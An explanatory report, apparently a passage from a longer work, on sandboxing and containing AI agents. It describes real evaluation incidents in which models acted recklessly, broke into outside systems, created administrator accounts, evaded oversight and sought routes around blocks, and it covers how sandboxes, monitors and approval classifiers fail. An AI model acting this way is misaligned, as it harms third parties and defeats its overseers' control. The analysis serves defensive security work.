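OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The agents had to break into fictional targets in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but the agents did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

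| Model | What the incident exposed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran its malicious package, and a security company's credentials and database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
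| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems | Broke in after failing to abort its task |

The setup again violated the principle of least privilege, since a test against fictional machines doesn't need internet access. Nothing enforced the statement in the instructions. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

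Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It later found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The difference matters for training, but a working network limit would have kept the models off the internet in either case.

Anthropic now requires outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and to keep the keys to the model outside the sandbox. It also wants them to first have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access. Partners should confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other routes. OpenAI saw this pattern too. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and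 these 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

A test that needs the internet can't run in a sealed environment. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Such tests need limits on which systems the agent may contact and a way to stop the agent.

### Layers that fail together

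Both companies responded by adding layers. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons. Suppose each of two layers fails in 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of attacks.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a service that both use. That cause brings both down in 0.1% of attacks. Each layer also fails for its own reasons in 0.9%, and these failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the figure for independent layers. If each layer fails with probability *p* and a share *b* of those failures has a common cause, the chance that *n* layers all fail is approximately

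*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*n*.

| Layers | If failures are independent | If a tenth share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

A third layer with the same weakness hardly helps, because the first term of the formula doesn't shrink as *n* grows. Halving the shared failures of two layers would help more, reducing the total to about 0.06%.

Even these figures are optimistic when the shared cause is a wrong setting. It leaves every run in that environment exposed until somebody corrects it, rather than failing in a random 0.1% of attacks, and an agent that finds it can use it every time. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from the same partner.

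OpenAI's sandboxes and network block both depended on the package service behaving properly, so they were not independent layers. Two firewalls that read the same configuration file have a similar problem, as do two services that one administrator's password can change. A designer can find such overlaps by listing what each layer needs, including its host, credentials, settings and administrators, and looking for entries that appear under more than one layer. OpenAI's report calls for independent controls and warns that agents may attack the control system itself. The company's new design includes measures to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

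The shared cause can also be a mistaken belief. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. They judged the model by its own reasoning, so they weren't independent of it. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour.

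### Behind the first boundary

If the first boundary fails, the damage depends on what the agent finds behind it. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve open-source agent systems for security testing. These systems typically have a worker, which runs commands and deals with the outside world, and an orchestrator, which runs the agent loop, stores its memory and directs the worker. Both usually run on the operator's computer.

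In ten of the twelve systems, an attacker who took over the worker could then take over that computer. Three of the ten had no sandbox. The other seven had one, but the attacker could escape it even when the researchers had switched on the strongest protection each system offered. The researchers blame weak separation between the parts and permissions that the parts didn't need.

Their defensive design also treats the model as untrusted and aims to limit the damage the model and its worker can do. The worker shouldn't hold the orchestrator's keys, and the orchestrator should treat whatever the worker returns as hostile. This separation is called segmentation.

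In the shop, the proxy holds a task token for each open case, and the issuing service can open all 50,000 customer records. Suppose five cases are open when the assistant breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the machine it runs on.

- If that machine runs only the sandbox, the assistant gains no new records, provided that the proxy still identifies each session correctly.
- If it also runs the proxy, the assistant can use the tokens for the five open cases and read 5 records.
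- If it runs the issuing service as well, the assistant can reach all 50,000.

The shop should therefore give the issuing service its own machine and administrators before it spends money on a second sandbox. The service must also check with the case system that a case is open. Otherwise, a compromised proxy could invent cases and collect the records one at a time.

OpenAI's new design extends the same reasoning by assuming that an entire cluster may be compromised. In July, agents that controlled one cluster had gained access to tokens for other services. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and has retired some shared internal services. Its internal services must also verify each other's identity before they communicate.

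### Detection, revocation and recovery

Segmentation limits how far a compromise can spread, but somebody still has to notice it. At OpenAI, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face only on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the service.

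Anthropic was slower to notice its own cases. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office criticised it for missing the earliest incident for about three months. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth case went unnoticed even longer, for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July report hadn't noticed anything either.

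OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. A response within an hour would have cut the five-day attack on the shop from 200 records to about two. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight, after improving its monitors on this kind of behaviour. Monitoring also needs access to what it monitors, which can be hard to arrange inside a virtual machine.

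Once staff detect a compromise, they have to take away the agent's access without shutting down everything else. Separate credentials make this easier. Each Cowork virtual machine, for example, has its own session token, which Anthropic can cancel without cancelling the user's. OpenAI's many test runs shared one credential for the package service, so cancelling it affected all of them.

Cancelling credentials may not be enough, because an attacker who has copied the key that signs them can make new ones. Responders must replace that key too. On 19 July, agents in a later test run used material left over from earlier activity to regain administrator access to the package service. Cancelling credentials also cannot recover stolen data.

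Recovery can also restore the original weakness. After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the package service, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The new service had fewer known flaws but did the same job for the same agents, so it was still part of the boundary. Responders need to repeat the threat modelling on a repaired system before restarting it.

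The second response went further. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down. Six days later it found another version still in use. An owner can only stop the agents it knows about, so recovery depends on a complete list of what is running and where.

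### Whether any boundary can hold a capable model

These incidents support the objection that containment will fail as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the boundary in the OpenAI case didn't follow the established principles, so the case doesn't show that the principles don't work. The principles have to be applied to the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes. The researchers accept that this is difficult, especially with large, general-purpose services.

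They also argue that explicit rules are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. People can read the rules and check them against a specification. If enforcement works, removing a permission can't allow anything the rules previously blocked. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, because it may fix one behaviour and worsen another.

This reply has a weakness. After almost any escape, somebody can name a principle that the design failed to meet, so naming one doesn't show that the designers could have met it in advance. The reply would be more convincing if the researchers specified a boundary first and capable models then failed to get past it.

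The objection makes several claims, and the evidence doesn't support them equally:

- Real boundaries contain flaws that nobody knows about. The OpenAI case supports this, since Artifactory had several.
- Agents can find and combine such flaws without human direction. The OpenAI case supports this strongly. Anthropic's incidents have no bearing on it, because the way out was already open.
- Agents will get through before anyone can stop them. The evidence for this is weak, because OpenAI had several warnings over nearly eight weeks.
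- Every boundary will eventually fail. No incident could establish this. In a review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, although models did exploit wrong settings. That is mildly reassuring, but the company's first search for incidents had missed one.

The objection also leaves out safeguards other than the boundary. OpenAI repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, which the original tests had omitted, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A determined attacker might undo some of that improvement, but accidental escapes would be much rarer.

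The cryptographer Matthew Green took up the dispute at the end of September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), where he describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He warns that the known incidents may be a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. He also notes that OpenAI had just paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot. This happened about a month after OpenAI published its plan for stronger isolation, so the plan had not yet closed every route, although OpenAI did detect the contact.

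Green is particularly critical of the response in July. OpenAI rebuilt the package service but didn't patch a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. The agents found new flaws themselves, but the boundary also had a known one, and staff were slow to react. The July incident therefore can't show how the same models would do against a small, fully patched boundary with someone ready to stop them.

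## Trading capability against containment

Every limit also reduces what the agent can do. The imaginary shop could make its assistant almost harmless by removing the database token and the mail tool, but the assistant could not then help a customer asking about her parcel. Owners have to decide how much usefulness to give up for a given amount of containment.

### Value minus expected loss

A simple way to set out the choice is

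net value = *V* − *qL*,

where *V* is what the agent is worth to its owner over some period, *q* is the probability of a compromise in that period, and *L* is the loss if one happens. Suppose a broad design, in which the agent can reach everything its user can, has *V* = 100 and *L* = 10,000. A contained design has *V* = 80 and *L* = 500. They are equally good when

100 − 10,000*q* = 80 − 500*q*,

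which gives *q* = 20/9,500, or about 0.21%.

| Probability of compromise | Broad design | Contained design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 79.75 |
| 0.21% | 79 | 78.95 |
| 1% | 0 | 75 |
| 5% | −400 | 55 |

The contained design leaves the owner at most 20 worse off than the broad one, but 455 better off if *q* is 5%.

An owner can measure *V* fairly well. The shop could switch off the assistant's memory for a month and count how many more cases staff have to finish. The effective blast radius from the threat model provides an estimate of *L*. *q* is the hardest to estimate. The published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100, fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. Neither rate is *q*, which also depends on how often anybody attacks and how often the agent goes wrong without being attacked.

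For a single decision, an owner who is unsure of *q* can use its average. Suppose the owner gives a 90% chance that *q* is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 3%, because somebody may find an attack that works well. The average is 0.345%, so the contained design is better, even though the broad one would be better at the most likely value of *q*. Starting with the contained design also lets the owner learn before giving the agent more access, which can be widened later, whereas leaked data can't be taken back.

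Averages are a poor guide when a loss is permanent. If *q* is 0.1% a month, the broad design is ahead by 10.5 a month on average, but the chance of at least one compromise over ten years is 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11%. A company that could not survive a loss of 10,000 would be accepting that chance of going out of business. Claude Code's automated approval system, discussed below, treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. It lets the agent edit project files without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits through version control, but it checks commands that could delete something permanently.

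The calculation also changes when other people bear part of the loss. If the owner bears only a fifth of any loss, the owner's share is 2,000 with the broad design and 100 with the contained one, and the break-even point rises to 20/1,900, or about 1.05%. At *q* = 0.5%, the owner would choose the broad design (90 against 79.5), even though the contained one is much better when everybody's losses are counted (50 for the broad design against 77.5). Agents often cause losses to people other than their owners. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. An owner who decides alone will tend to choose too little containment unless contracts, insurance or the law make the owner pay for harm to others.

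### The same choice in three products

Anthropic makes this trade differently in each of its three main products. The table follows Anthropic's May 2026 description of them and covers Cowork in its original local form.

| Product | Ceiling on usefulness | Overhead | Reliance on the user | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Low: no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | Starting a container | None | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers |
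| Claude Code | High: the developer's files, command line and, with permission, network | Little | User must understand shell commands | The project folder |
| Cowork | In between: shared folders and any connectors | Starting a whole virtual machine | None, by Anthropic's account | The shared folder |

The products differ mainly because they have different users. Anthropic reasoned that a developer can read shell commands and already installs software from strangers several times a week, so asking for permission is at least workable. An office worker can't be expected to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork a fixed boundary that users didn't have to make exceptions to.

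"None" is too favorable to Cowork, because the user still decides which folder to share and which connectors to add. Someone who shares a folder containing ten years of tax records makes *L* much larger without seeing a permission prompt. Claude Code's blast radius is limited to the project folder only while the sandbox is on and nobody approves an exception.

### What isolation cost Cowork

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop to the host computer because start-up faults in the virtual machine had been freezing the whole product. Claude can still answer when the virtual machine fails, and can help find the fault. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, they broke when it was updated, and some had to connect to a database or another program on the host anyway.

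Anthropic calls the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network access of any code the agent runs. That seems reasonable for code. But the loop, which handles text from strangers, now runs on the user's computer, so a flaw in it could expose the computer directly. That makes the loop part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic accepted a little more risk to make the product more reliable. Reliability also matters for security, because a design can't protect users who abandon it when it keeps freezing.

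Isolation caused a different problem for companies. Many install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers, which watches running programs for signs of a break-in. This software sees Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it, so the company's security team can't monitor Claude there. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not live monitoring. If a team collects the logs once a day, an attack may run for most of a day before anyone can notice it. A boundary that reduces *L* by limiting reach can therefore also increase it by delaying the response. Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for discussing this problem with companies.

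### Asking the user instead

In principle, human approval keeps the capability of the broad design without its risk, because the agent can do anything once a person agrees. Claude Code started out this way, reading files freely but asking before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw users paying less attention, and its logs showed that they approved about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

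A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic reports better evidence in the same article. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so developers with something to lose may do better, but 13.6% is still very low for a control meant to stop dangerous commands.

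Approval prompts can tell users too little and appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever that script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

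Containment can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%, because most commands could no longer do much harm and didn't need approval. With fewer prompts, users could give each one more thought. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A gap in the sandbox lets through commands that a user might have questioned.

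Rules that users write in advance could also reduce the number of prompts, but they did badly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants who set rules mostly chose "ask", which only put off the decision, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

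By those figures, people who approved each action did about 6 points better than automated review, whereas in Anthropic's experiment people did far worse. The gap in Yan's study is small enough to be chance. Task length may explain the rest of the difference between the studies, since 18 prompts are few enough to read and Anthropic's testers got worse as the number of prompts increased. Human approval probably works best for a handful of consequential actions a day, and a well-contained agent should produce only about that many prompts.

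### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The first two, reading or searching files and editing files in the project, run without a check. The third covers everything else, including shell commands and web requests, and goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Leaving those out makes it harder for the agent's arguments, or text from a web page it has read, to get a harmful action approved.

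The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff and on 52 overeager actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
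| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are overeager. With both stages, the classifier stops about 8 of the 10 and blocks about 40 harmless actions. The first stage alone would stop roughly one more, but it would also block about 800 more harmless actions. Anthropic chose the convenience of the second stage, which is sensible if a needless block only means a retry and the company can repair the worst action that gets through. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

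In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from the kind of work they were doing. The harm was also graded by a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and 7% still got through after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic published all of these figures about its own product, including those from outside testers.

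Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode in March. It became the default on several plans in August, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode lowers *q* but doesn't change *L*, because an action that the classifier wrongly allows can do as much damage as one that a tired user approves. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task. Anthropic tells it not to work around the block, and stops it after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. But searching for another route also led OpenAI's agents through the package service, so auto mode is safer inside a sandbox.

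### Separation of duties

Two studies measure both capability and containment. In the more recent, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system in which no component can both propose and approve an action. A planner drafts the action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval works once and covers the exact bytes of the file that will run, so an agent can't get a harmless script approved and then swap in another.

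Jing tested eight versions on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to get a disguised forbidden command past the rules, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual form. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could have run.

| Version | Attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs commands directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rules that check the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
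| Full separation of duties | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a file check and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The file check made no difference to these attacks, so the sandbox accounts for the whole fall from 30.8% to 7.7% in the last step, and for all of the refused tasks. Jing traces those refusals to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed writing to a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which didn't. Some of the lost capability therefore comes from a configuration fault that the designer could fix without weakening any important protection.

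To apply these figures to the net-value model, let *a* be the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action, and suppose that a refused task loses its whole value. Direct execution is then worth 100 − 0.983*aL*, and the full system is worth 88.9 − 0.077*aL*. The full system is worth more once *aL* exceeds about 12. With *L* = 10,000, this threshold corresponds to a harmful attempt in about one period out of 800.

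Jing also gave three hosted models the cases as text and told them to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised commands, and GPT-6 Astra let through all of them. These results look worse than they are because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent might approve its own request. An attentive person answering those requests would have stopped many of the commands. The models also saw a smaller sample of cases than the full system did.

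The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, or 7.6%. The similar rates are weak support for the model, because it had predicted none of those five. One of them deleted a file outside the workspace, because the sandbox blocked deletions on its own drive but not on another. In a comparison run without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore. Jing did the study alone on one Windows machine, and the refusal rate, based on 6 refusals out of 54, has a wide margin of error, from about 5% to 22%.

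### AgentSandbox

Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much smaller loss of capability. Their design, AgentSandbox, creates a temporary agent for each task. A data minimiser selects the information that agent receives, a firewall with fixed rules checks its traffic with outside services, and a filter checks what it returns. They ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o and compared AgentSandbox with four other defences and with no defence. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four settings.

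| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Injection detector that stops the agent | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Marking the user's request | 75.8% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.8% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

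(The paper's text gives the attack success rate without a defence as 58.84%, but that is the average for tasks completed under attack. The rates in its own table average 44.35%.)

AgentSandbox completed 77 of the 97 tasks, three fewer than the undefended agent. The detector let few attacks through, but it halted the agent so often that hardly anyone would use it.

There is some reason to doubt that containment requires so little loss of capability. The main results cover one fixed style of attack, a message that claims to come from the user, and attacks that adapt to a defence have beaten other defences that scored well. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The data minimiser and the temporary agent's own checks are also language models following prompts, so part of the containment depends on model judgement, which an attacker could try to fool.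 CaMeL, which fixes the agent's program before it reads untrusted text, lowered the scores of even strong recent models by about 13 points on a different benchmark.

### Limits that are too tight

The case against heavy containment is that an agent with too few permissions fails at its job, and its users then find a way round the limits. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides good support for the first claim. The study ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full rights and then under restrictions typical of large companies. The strictest setting removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited the network to 205 approved domains. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost.

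Agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. They rebuilt missing tools from source code or looked for substitute data, and many ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. An owner who tightens the limits should therefore allow for higher costs as well as more failures.

Containment reduced success unevenly across tasks, which weakens the general case against it. On 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest setting, and success hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On 32 others, the policy blocked something the solution needed, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The remaining seven were impossible under the policy. An owner can run this kind of check before deploying any agent, then loosen a limit only for the tasks that need it.

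Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. It lowered the average on the 82 possible tasks from 72.5% to 66.9%, and adding the network and file limits lowered it further to 65.1%. Those later limits might have lowered success more if applied alone. But on these tasks, the network limit, which does most to stop data theft, seems to have lowered success fairly little. The study, by the company Accomplish AI, measures how much the restrictions reduce success but does not test whether they stop attacks.

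The argument about workarounds is old. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include psychological acceptability, which means protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly. Zhang and colleagues recall Robert Morris's three rules for a secure computer, which are not to own one, not to turn it on and not to use it. Anthropic's usage figures show people bypassing a control that gets in their way. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

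Suppose a quarter of users do the same to the contained design and in effect run the broad one. The average value rises to 85, but the average loss rises from 500 to 2,875. A looser design with *V* = 85 and *L* = 1,000 would be better than this mix at any value of *q*, if people left it switched on. At *q* = 2%, the contained design is worth 70 if everyone keeps it and 27.5 if a quarter don't, while the looser one is worth 65. A company can also prevent the workaround by giving users no switch, as Cowork's first design did, but some users may then take the work to a tool the company doesn't control.

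### Capabilities that wait

An owner can also decline to deploy the agent, which has a net value of zero and is therefore the best choice whenever both designs have a negative net value. In the original example, the contained design stays positive until *q* reaches 16%, which suggests that waiting should be rare. Waiting is the best choice more often when containment can't reduce *L*. The agencies that advise companies to keep agents to low-risk tasks are in effect saying that many owners are in this position today.

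When the user is the attacker, only the model's developer can limit the harm, by restricting what the model will do or who can have it. Sandboxes and network limits on a customer's machine depend on the customer wanting them. Someone who wants to use a capable model to break into other people's systems will leave these controls out, and the victims have no say in that decision.

Anthropic did not ship Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high. It expects that releasing similarly capable models more broadly will become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards improve. This amounts to waiting for *L* and *q* to fall. If *V* = 100, *L* = 10,000 and *q* = 2%, releasing now is worth −100. If a year of repairs cuts *L* to 2,000, releasing then is worth 60. The delay helps only if defenders use the time, and it helps less if someone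 else releases an equally capable model first.

Anthropic argues that as agents take on the work of whole teams, the value lost by not deploying them strongly favours adoption, as long as developers can make the products safe. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the value it describes is real, and an owner who left *V* out of the calculation would never deploy anything.

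A middle course is to release a model with limits, as with Claude Fable 5, a later model. Classifiers flag requests that could serve attackers as well as defenders, and by default the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers those instead. This can deny legitimate users the more capable model for many requests. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of Fable 5's requests, although no attacker had written any of the tasks. The user can't remove this limit, unlike a sandbox on their own machine, but it relies on a classifier's judgement, so it reduces *q* without guaranteeing a ceiling on *L*.

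A model withheld from release still needs containment at the company that built it and at the partners that test it. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems during an evaluation that involved no customers. A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to release still has to run it somewhere, and that environment needs the developer's strongest boundary.
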